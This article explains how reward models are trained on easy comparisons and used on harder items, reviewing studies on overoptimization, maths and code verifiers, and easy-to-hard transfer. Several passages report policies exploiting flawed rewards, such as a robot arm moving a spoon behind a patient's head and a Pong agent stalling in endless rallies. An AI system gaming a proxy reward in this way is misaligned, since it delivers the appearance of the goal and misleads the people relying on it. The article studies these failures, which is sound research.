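# Training reward models on easy comparisons and using them on hard cases

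## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and where it is then used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an output, such as an answer to a question or a few seconds of a robot's movement, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers train one when they cannot write down a formula for quality but people can recognise it. The labels are usually comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. The reward model learns from many such choices to score outputs that nobody has judged, and developers use the scores to improve the policy, which is the system that produces the outputs. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

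Using a reward model depends on its scores being accurate for items that people haven't labelled. People judge short texts, simple problems and simulated robots more cheaply and reliably than long documents, expert work or real machines. The range of items they label (the labelling distribution) therefore rarely matches the range the reward model scores in use (the deployment distribution). Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model trained only on labels for easy items performs well on hard ones.

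### From choices to scores

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, and the researchers excluded the pairs that could not be compared from the training data. A typical judgment took three to five seconds. With 900 judgments, gathered in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that is hard to specify by hand. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

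To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(a) for the score of output a. The model sets the probability that a person picks a over b at

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Training then adjusts r so that the recorded choices become probable, by minimising the average of

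loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The gradient is about seven times as large in the second case. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes its parameters. Christiano and colleagues added a correction that assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

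The loss depends only on differences between scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Because the scores have no fixed zero, they can only show that one answer should be preferred to another for the same prompt, not that either is good. What the model can learn therefore depends on which answers are paired. Zhao notes that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the model may learn about format or when to refuse a request, but little about subtle truthfulness.

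### Picking among samples and training a policy

The simpler use of the scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

The other use is to train the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard objective, in which the policy maximises its expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, so a larger β keeps the two closer together.

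This objective has an exact solution. Zhao shows that the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), so an error in r changes an answer's odds exponentially. With β at 0.5, an answer whose score is 2 points too high has e^4, or about 55, times the odds it should have against a correctly scored answer.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, ends with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts. The prompts come from a dataset with human preference labels, but the labels are not used at this stage. The rewards come instead from an off-the-shelf open reward model, with a penalty on length. Whoever labelled the comparisons used to train that reward model could not have seen the answers it scored here.

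### Four gaps between labelled and deployed items

Labelled and deployed items can differ in at least four ways, and evidence about one gap does not automatically carry over to another.

- **Difficulty.** Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of a set of competition mathematics problems and applied them to levels 4 and 5. The kind of task stays the same and the problems get harder.
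- **Length.** A person compares two short passages, or two clips of a second or so, and the reward model then scores a whole document or a whole game. Short items can also leave out what a judge needs. Christiano and colleagues' method never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human labels, and they suspected that short clips of it were confusing to judge.
- **Expertise.** A layperson who compares two answers about drug doses can tell which is clearer, but may have no way of telling which is dangerous.
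- **Environment.** The items come from a different setting, as when people judge a robot in simulation and the reward model then scores a real one.

One deployed item can cross several of these gaps, as a long technical report by a specialist crosses three. Zhao lists three reasons why a model with a tiny error on its training distribution may fail on another one. The new items may lie in a region the training data never covered. The right judgment may follow a different rule for the new items. Or the model may rely on a shortcut feature, a property that went with quality in the labelled items but may not elsewhere.

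### Easy to judge and easy to solve

"Easy" has two senses in this literature. An item can be easy for people to judge, so labels for it are cheap and mostly right, or easy for the policy to solve, so the policy usually gets it right. The backflip was easy to judge but hard to produce. A summary of a long book is the reverse, since a language model can write one in about a minute while a careful judge has to read the book first.

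Sun and colleagues start from the premise that evaluation is easier than generation, so a reward model might keep working at a level of difficulty where the policy mostly fails. But their five levels rank problems by how hard they are to solve. For someone with the answer key, checking the final answer at level 5 takes no longer than at level 1. The researchers set aside the solutions to the hard problems to imitate a world without them. This is reasonable because it lets them measure the result, but the experiment still differs from a task that nobody can judge.

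Labels come from cases that are easy to judge, partly because they cost less. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. If each judgment took an hour, the same number would cost about $36,000 at that wage, and specialists would charge much more. Speed also matters because a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of output, and by the time slow labels arrive, its output has changed.

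The remaining reason is labelling error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people make preference judgments under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Such mistakes do not average out, because they all favour the same kind of answer. Dataset builders try to screen out doubtful labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had three to five annotators judge each pair independently, so that pairs without a confident human preference could be left out of training. In 22% of the samples, the annotators disagreed and had no overall preference. Screening gives cleaner labels, but it probably also leaves the data with a larger share of pairs that are easy to judge.

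### An invented example: accuracy and polish

Suppose people label 100 pairs of answers to easy questions and always pick the more accurate answer. In 95 of the pairs, that answer is also the more polished one, since someone who knows the material tends to write it up well. On hard questions, a polished answer is often a bluff, and the more accurate answer is the more polished one in only 40 pairs out of 100. A reward model that scores only accuracy would pick the more accurate answer in every pair, easy or hard. One that scores only polish would match the labels on 95 of the easy pairs but pick the more accurate answer in only 40 of the hard ones.

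| | 100 easy pairs | 100 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate answer is also more polished | 95 | 40 |
| More accurate answer is less polished | 5 | 60 |
| Pairs the accuracy model ranks correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs the polish model ranks correctly | 95% | 40% |

A developer who tests the polish model on easy pairs sees 95% accuracy and has no obvious reason to worry, but the same model does worse than a coin toss on hard pairs. Both models do equally well on the 95 easy pairs in which the qualities coincide, so only the 5 pairs in which the qualities disagree could have revealed a difference between the models.

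The training loss does push the model to rank those 5 pairs correctly, because a polish score ranks them wrongly and wrongly ranked pairs produce the largest gradients. The model can reduce the loss either by learning to score accuracy or by memorising the five odd cases. The labels also have to be right on these pairs, where polish is most likely to mislead the judges. If the judges choose the more polished answer in 3 of the 5, the polish model matches 98 of the 100 labels and the accuracy model 97, so the data favour the polish model. Labelling more easy pairs at random helps slowly, because only one in twenty is useful, so some methods deliberately choose informative pairs.

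Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance from the mouth and its front-to-back position changed together. The reward model learned to rely on the position. It ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a policy trained against it moved the spoon toward the patient's head and then behind it. That policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In another task, reaching for a target, test accuracy was 96.6% and success fell from 83% to 10%. The labels came from the true reward function and covered more than 50,000 comparisons, so neither labeling errors nor a shortage of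 data can explain the failures.

### Why a trained policy needs more than good average accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, whereas optimization selects for high scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand is polished nonsense that gets the top score. Such an answer appears in about one random test pair in 500, so it barely changes measured accuracy. But best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, would select such an answer in 1.6% of cases when n is 16 and in 63% when n is 1,000.

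Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for the human judges. It labelled pairs of outputs, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then optimized against a small model while tracking the large model's score, which counted as the truth. The true score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimization: raising the reward model's score so far that true quality stops rising or falls. For best-of-n the true score followed

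R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Under reinforcement learning the true score also rose and fell, along a slightly different curve. In their experiments a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not raise the true score available at a given distance, though they cautioned that this might depend on the settings.

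Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same decline in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra labels help. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. In both this study and that of Gao and colleagues, the stand-in judge was as reliable on hard pairs as on easy ones. The decline can therefore occur without an easy-to-hard gap, and any such gap is an additional problem.

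Accuracy also predicts results better when a reward model is used for best-of-n selection than when it is used to train a policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2* and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on their benchmark and results under best-of-16. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the correlation largely disappeared. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers produced poor ones. The poor results came when the reward model and the policy had different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. The difference in prompts is a mild version of the gap between labelling and deployment.

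*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies. In a simplified mathematical setting, an error has little effect on training if the policy almost never produces the output, or if the output is bad and its score stays below the policy's average. An inflated score for a bad output that the policy already produces often can stall training for a long time. Some errors even help, such as a low score for a mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise have settled on. In the paper's experiments with 13 reward models, neither ordinary accuracy nor versions weighted for harm reached a correlation of 0.4 with the policy's improvement.

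In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. When they collected all their labels at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They addressed this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy changed, which works as long as people can still judge what the policy produces.

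## Maths and code: reward models trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

Sun and colleagues took their problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and treated difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. All their maths results come from the same 500 test problems, and the published averages imply that 238 were easy and 262 hard.

The policies were Llemma 7B and 34B, open language models for mathematics with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned them on worked solutions to the easy problems, from two datasets. In PRM800K, a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labelled each step. In MetaMath, ChatGPT wrote the solutions, and the step labels used to train the reward model come from a companion dataset, Math-Shepherd. Those labels are assigned automatically from known final answers, not by people. A model finishes the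 solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Each label in these experiments marks a single solution, or a single step, as right or wrong, rather than comparing answers. The reward model learns to predict the probability that the solution or step is right. A high score therefore means it is probably correct, whereas a Bradley–Terry score only ranks an answer against others to the same prompt.

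An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. To train theirs, Sun and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and checked the final answers against the answer key. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct, so its step scores have to be combined into one score for the solution. If four steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.28 and 0.95, their product is 0.25 and their minimum is 0.28, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score either way. Sun and colleagues used the product for voting and the minimum for best-of-n. They also trained a combined model on both kinds of label.

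On test sets where guessing would score 50%, the process model judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of final outcomes. The outcome model scored 64.3% on steps and 71.7% on outcomes, and the combined model scored 79.8% and 74.4%. When trained on PRM800K, the combined model was also the best at choosing among sampled solutions. With MetaMath, adding outcome labels did not significantly improve results, perhaps because MetaMath's step labels already come from final answers.

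The two types differ less than their training suggests. The outcome model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed more closely with the process model's predictions than with those labels. This is probably because a model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

Majority voting, the simplest way to use many samples, picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Best-of-n picks the answer from the single highest-scoring solution. In this invented example with six solutions, each method picks a different answer.

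| Final answer | Scores of the solutions that reach it | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.60, 0.55 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

Majority voting picks 12, weighted voting 15 and best-of-n 20. Weighted voting is more robust than best-of-n because one inflated score rarely decides the result. It also did better in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and they suspected that overoptimization was hurting best-of-n.

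One real case is a level-5 problem that asks for the length of a hallway, given that a robot takes 90 seconds to travel down it and 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The policy gave the wrong answer of 36 metres 139 times, in effect dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units. It gave the correct answer, 10 metres, 99 times. The combined reward model's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting picked the correct answer where majority voting did not.

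The 34B model reached 52.5% on the full test set by choosing among 1,024 samples per problem in this way. The best majority-voting result listed for a 34B model trained on easy problems was 46.0%, with 256 samples. Weighted voting also gained more over majority voting on hard problems than on easy ones. Even a 7B reward model improved the choices among the 34B policy's solutions. The reward models generalized best in algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability.

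### What the hard questions added in training

The other headline figure is the 7B model's score of 34.0% after reinforcement learning. The best earlier result that Sun and colleagues cite is 33.0%, or five fewer problems solved out of 500, from a model trained on all five levels.

The study compared several training methods. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. Iterative DPO samples several solutions to each question, pairs high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones, trains the policy directly on the pairs, and repeats. The answer key covered only easy questions, so on hard questions the reward came entirely from the process reward model. The table gives the reported percentages as numbers of problems solved.

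| Training data | Method | Questions used | Reward | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Fine-tuning only | Easy | None | 67 | 32 (12.2%) |
| PRM800K | PPO | Easy | Answer key | 100 | 37 (14.1%) |
| PRM800K | PPO | All | Answer key and process model | 108 | 39 (14.9%) |
| MetaMath | Fine-tuning only | Easy | None | 105 | 39 (14.9%) |
| MetaMath | PPO | Easy | Answer key | 121 | 40 (15.3%) |
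| MetaMath | PPO | All | Answer key and process model | 128 | 42 (16.0%) |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | Easy | Answer key and process model | 128 | 42 (16.0%) |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | All | Answer key and process model | 118 | 28 (10.7%) |

With PPO, the runs that added hard questions solved two more hard problems on each dataset, a gain of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. This could easily be chance, because the sampling error on 262 problems at this success rate is about 2 points. The PPO runs on easy questions alone also had no process reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding hard questions. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where the policy solved seven or eight more.

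The two iterative DPO runs differ only in the questions used, and adding hard questions reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. The run on easy questions alone also reached the headline 34.0% overall, so that result does not depend on training with hard questions.

Reward model errors probably don't fully explain the fall. Sun and colleagues also ran versions that used the true answers to the hard questions to train the policy. Iterative DPO solved 32 hard problems this way, ten fewer than with easy questions alone. PPO with the answer key for all questions solved 28 hard problems on PRM800K and 35 on MetaMath, also worse than PPO on easy questions. A 7B model that rarely solves hard problems may learn little from a reward for solving them.

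One argument for the easy-trained reward model is that PPO training on all questions produced a model that solved more hard problems with it than with the full answer key, 11 more on one dataset and 7 more on the other. Step scores can give credit for a partly correct attempt, which a final-answer check can't do. Some of the advantage may still come from better feedback on the easy questions.

Part of the improvement from PPO may also be a change of style. Sun and colleagues think PPO worked especially well on PRM800K because the fine-tuned policy was weak and changed a lot during training. One of their examples asks for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot, which is 864. The policy wrongly answered 6 both before and after PPO, but the format changed from a paragraph to a series of short lines, most of them beginning with "So".

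### Do evaluators generalize better than generators?

Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. Their main evidence is that weighted voting has a larger advantage over majority voting on hard problems than on easy ones. But majority voting already gets many easy problems right, which leaves the reward model fewer errors to correct. A larger gain on hard problems therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reward model generalizes better than the policy.

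A more direct test would compare reward models trained on easy problems with reward models trained on all levels, and then do the same for policies. The charts for weighted voting and best-of-n show only reward models trained on easy data. The paper does include the comparison for policies, and those trained only on easy problems did no worse on hard ones than those trained on all levels. On PRM800K, the 7B policy solved 12.2% of hard problems after fine-tuning on easy ones, 9.9% after fine-tuning on all levels and 13.0% after fine-tuning on hard ones. On MetaMath, the figures were 14.9%, 13.7% and 15.3%. Policies lost so little by training on easy problems in this setting that there was little room for reward models to generalise better.

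Later work on policies found larger gaps. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on a different difficulty level, and tested them on an equal mix of all five levels. The models trained on levels 4 and 5 did best, and those trained on easier levels failed to generalize to harder problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found limited transfer, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, although Hase and colleagues had found in 2024 that training on easy exam questions worked well. If policies do generalize poorly, evaluators have more room to generalize better, but showing that they do requires giving both the same test.

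The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a reward model trained on easy problems can add information about solutions to hard ones that counting the policy's votes does not provide.

### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with APPS, a set of programming problems graded as introductory, interview or competition level. They used introductory problems to fine-tune Code Llama models and to train outcome reward models. The reward model then picked one program out of 16 for each of 500 test problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

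The 34B model's overall success rate was 8.0% with a single program chosen by the policy and 13.0% with best-of-16. A 34B model fine-tuned on all three grades got 7.8% without a reward model.

The paper also reports how often at least one of the 16 programs was correct, which sets the limit for any method of choosing among them. The reward model's improvement over random choice can therefore be compared across grades as a share of the possible gain. On the 300 interview problems, a single random sample from the 34B model solved about 16, the reward model's choices solved 32, and perfect choices would have solved 55, so the reward model achieved about 41% of the possible gain. On the 100 introductory problems, the figures were 19, 30 and 44, a share of 44%. For the 7B models, the share was higher on interview problems (44%) than on introductory ones (29%).

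This is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that an evaluator's skill can carry over to harder problems. The evidence doesn't extend to the 100 competition problems, where best-of-16 solved only 3 with either model, too few to show how well the reward model was choosing.

### Why maths and code are favourable cases

A hard maths problem often needs more steps than an easy one, but many of those steps can be familiar, such as rearranging an equation. A model that has learned to check those steps on easy problems can therefore check much of a hard solution. The results by topic fit this explanation. In algebra, a mistake usually breaks a rule that also applies in easy problems, whereas in counting problems the method can be wrong even if every line of arithmetic is right.

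Right-or-wrong answers also let researchers label thousands of solutions automatically and add up votes for each answer, because many different solutions end in the same number. Two good summaries of a book will almost never be identical, so weighted voting has no direct equivalent for summaries. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several valid answers whose quality depends on context. A learned reward model can still score these answers, but its scores are a proxy for what people want.

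The easy and hard problems in MATH also use the same notation and have the same kind of answer. Transfer may be weaker when the form of the problem changes, even if the underlying task doesn't. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained language models on planning problems written as graphs or code. The models did not reliably improve on equivalent problems in ordinary language. They were policies, not reward models, but a reward model that scores text has to handle the same change of form.

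A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts check solutions that reached the right answer. The experts found reasoning errors in 3.5% of these solutions for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Grading hard problems by their final answers would therefore label many faulty solutions as good. Sun and colleagues also grade by final answer, so some of the hard problems they count as solved may have been solved with faulty reasoning.

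### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, or correctly report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder still.

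The benchmark can be used to test easy-to-hard generalization with all of MATH as the easy side, including the levels that were hard for Llemma. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, whose human labels cover only MATH problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared it with models trained on automatic step labels in the style of Math-Shepherd, and with models trained on step labels from a large language model acting as a judge.

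| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process model, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Process model, automatic labels | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Process model, labels from a language model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The process model trained on human labels lost 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH. GPT-4o, which had no special training on these labels, also lost 10 points, so some of the decline comes from the problems being harder to judge and need not be a failure to generalize. The process model lost points mostly by missing errors. On Omni-MATH it accepted 86.1% of sound solutions but located the error in only 29.8% of faulty ones.

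The process model trained on automatic labels did much worse on hard problems. It had the best GSM8K score of the three process models, but scored only about 20 on both of the hardest sets, despite having more than three times as much training data as the model with human labels. Testing the three only on grade-school problems would therefore have favoured the one that did worst on Olympiad problems. Automatic labels become less accurate on harder problems because a model more often reaches the right answer from a wrong step, or the wrong answer from a right one.

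Training data limited to MATH can still be useful for harder problems. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a 1.5B process reward model trained only on MATH that beat the same-sized Skywork-PRM-1.5B on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, despite using an older base model.

People also found the harder problems difficult to judge. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see reference solutions, but the first three annotators agreed on the error in only 47.8% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 66.7% of faulty GSM8K ones. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The real decline with difficulty may therefore be steeper than the scores show.

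### Stronger policies and harder proofs

Sun and colleagues' finding that reward models beat majority voting did not hold in a test with a stronger policy. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is much better at maths than Llemma. Across seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 66.2%, while best-of-8 with the human-labelled process model averaged 64.9%. On OlympiadBench the two were almost level, at 44.4% and 44.0%. Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n rather than the weighted voting that had worked better for Sun and colleagues, so this is not an exact replication.

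Zhang and colleagues then built better process models by keeping automatic labels only where a language model agreed on where the error was. Best-of-8 with the resulting 7B and 72B models averaged 67.6% and 69.3%, and the 72B model scored 71.1 on Omni-MATH in ProcessBench. These results show that a learned reward can help a stronger policy with hard problems. They are weaker evidence of easy-to-hard generalization, because Zhang and colleagues used about 500,000 questions with known answers and did not hold back the hard ones.

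The study also found that a reward model's best-of-8 score can be a poor guide to whether it checks reasoning. Of the three types of label in the table above, the automatic ones gave the best average in best-of-8 and the worst in ProcessBench. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty steps, so a process model can lose marks for correctly rejecting such a solution.

Several newer benchmarks cover other kinds of errors and tasks. *PRMBench* (2025) has 83,456 step labels and found significant weaknesses in the 25 models tested. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes MR-Ben, which covers medicine, biology and code as well as maths. *ToolPRMBench* applies step checking to agents that use software tools.

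The most demanding test so far is *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses recent Olympiad problems, most of them requiring proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The best process model from Zhang and colleagues, which averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at finding the first error. It scored 35.5 when judging every step separately, a task on which random guessing would have scored 50. The drop reflects more than harder questions, because the solutions also came from stronger models and the grading was stricter. A step failed if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

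GPT-5 scored 85.8 on the same step-by-step task, so the problems were possible to judge. Weaker judges failed by accepting nearly every step. Longer reasoning raised the score of one open model, gpt-oss-120B, from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over many quick judgments made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also examined the premise that evaluation is easier than generation by having each of the three models that wrote the solutions grade its own steps. The share graded correctly was usually higher than the share written correctly. This is easy to achieve, because a model that marked every step "correct" would score the same for grading as for writing, and would only need to catch a few errors, without many false alarms, to score higher for grading. All the language models they tested as judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve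 very hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some of that ability may be necessary for checking. Similarly, the ProcessBench annotators, even with doctoral-level training, hesitated over a solution when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves.

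## Exam questions: training on easy labels compared with training on hard ones

Exam questions are convenient for comparing easy and hard training data because they come with answer keys and often a grade level. The studies in this section train models to answer such questions, not to score answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. They can show whether what a pretrained language model learns from easy labels still helps on harder material, which is relevant because a reward model usually starts from the same kind of pretrained model. However, these studies don't test how well a learned score remains accurate once a policy is trained to raise it.

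### How much of the gap easy examples close

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the same model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. They measured the "supervision gap recovered":

gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

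They used seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh is how little probability smaller models gave to the right answer. In the main experiments, Llama-2 70B saw eight or ten worked examples in its prompt. The accuracy columns below cover questions of all difficulties, with the prompt examples chosen at random.

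| Dataset | Easy and hard examples | Gap recovered (95% interval) | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 and grade 8 | 96% ± 10 | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| MMLU (science and maths) | High school and college | 97% ± 59 | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1–2 steps and 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 | 62.4% | 72.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2–3 steps and 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 | 4.8% | 56.2% |

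Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave over no examples. But the model already did well on ARC without examples, and examples of any kind added only about six points, so easy examples had little room to fall short of hard ones. The recovery percentage is also imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. For StrategyQA, its interval runs from below zero to well above 100%.

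Eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic, so much of the 51-point gain on GSM8K probably came from showing it how to set out its working, which easy examples can do just as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested whether format alone explained their results on MMLU and StrategyQA by using trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation on those two benchmarks.

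The researchers attribute the result to easy examples drawing out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. If so, the result depends on the model already knowing the hard material. They also could not rule out that the pretraining data contained the test questions.

One of the methods Hase and colleagues tested is similar to a reward model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input, on 160 questions. It scored each answer option and predicted the highest-scoring one. They report that the recovered share stayed high across datasets for prompting and fine-tuning, which they call the two most effective methods, so transfer was probably less consistent for the probe. The probe also ranked only options written for an exam, not answers from a policy trained to score well.

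Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the performance gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different definition of difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The test-takers here were language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

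P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i))),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question as the two opponents. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using answers from a public leaderboard that covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. The ranking hardly changed when they used only a random quarter of the models. They split each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

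Gains were largest in the bins closest in difficulty to the training bin and shrank with distance, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original in distant bins. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions but much less with the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy was also poor. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. Accuracy on ARC hardly changed whichever bin was used for training. On GSM8K, there was moderate transfer for Qwen models and almost none for Llama models.

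The researchers did not test a model on its own training bin, so the closest comparison for a hard bin is a model trained on a neighbouring one. Models trained on hard bins often improved on other hard questions, while models trained on easy bins did not do so consistently. A score below the original model's does not prove that transfer failed, because fine-tuning can lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When the researchers fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model fell below its original score, and they had to substitute correct solutions written by language models. The decline in scores as the training and test bins get further apart is better evidence, because a general loss from fine-tuning would not by itself follow the order of the bins.

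### Why people and models find different questions hard

Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty were almost unrelated to their own difficulty estimates. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in GSM8K, though the correlation with reasoning steps in MATH was −0.08. The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got that question wrong. A college question about which class of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another was in the easiest bin.

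A question's school grade mostly reflects when pupils learn the topic. The enzyme question requires knowing a term that few people learn before college but that a language model has read many times. The ball question requires no special vocabulary, only a correct understanding of a simple situation.

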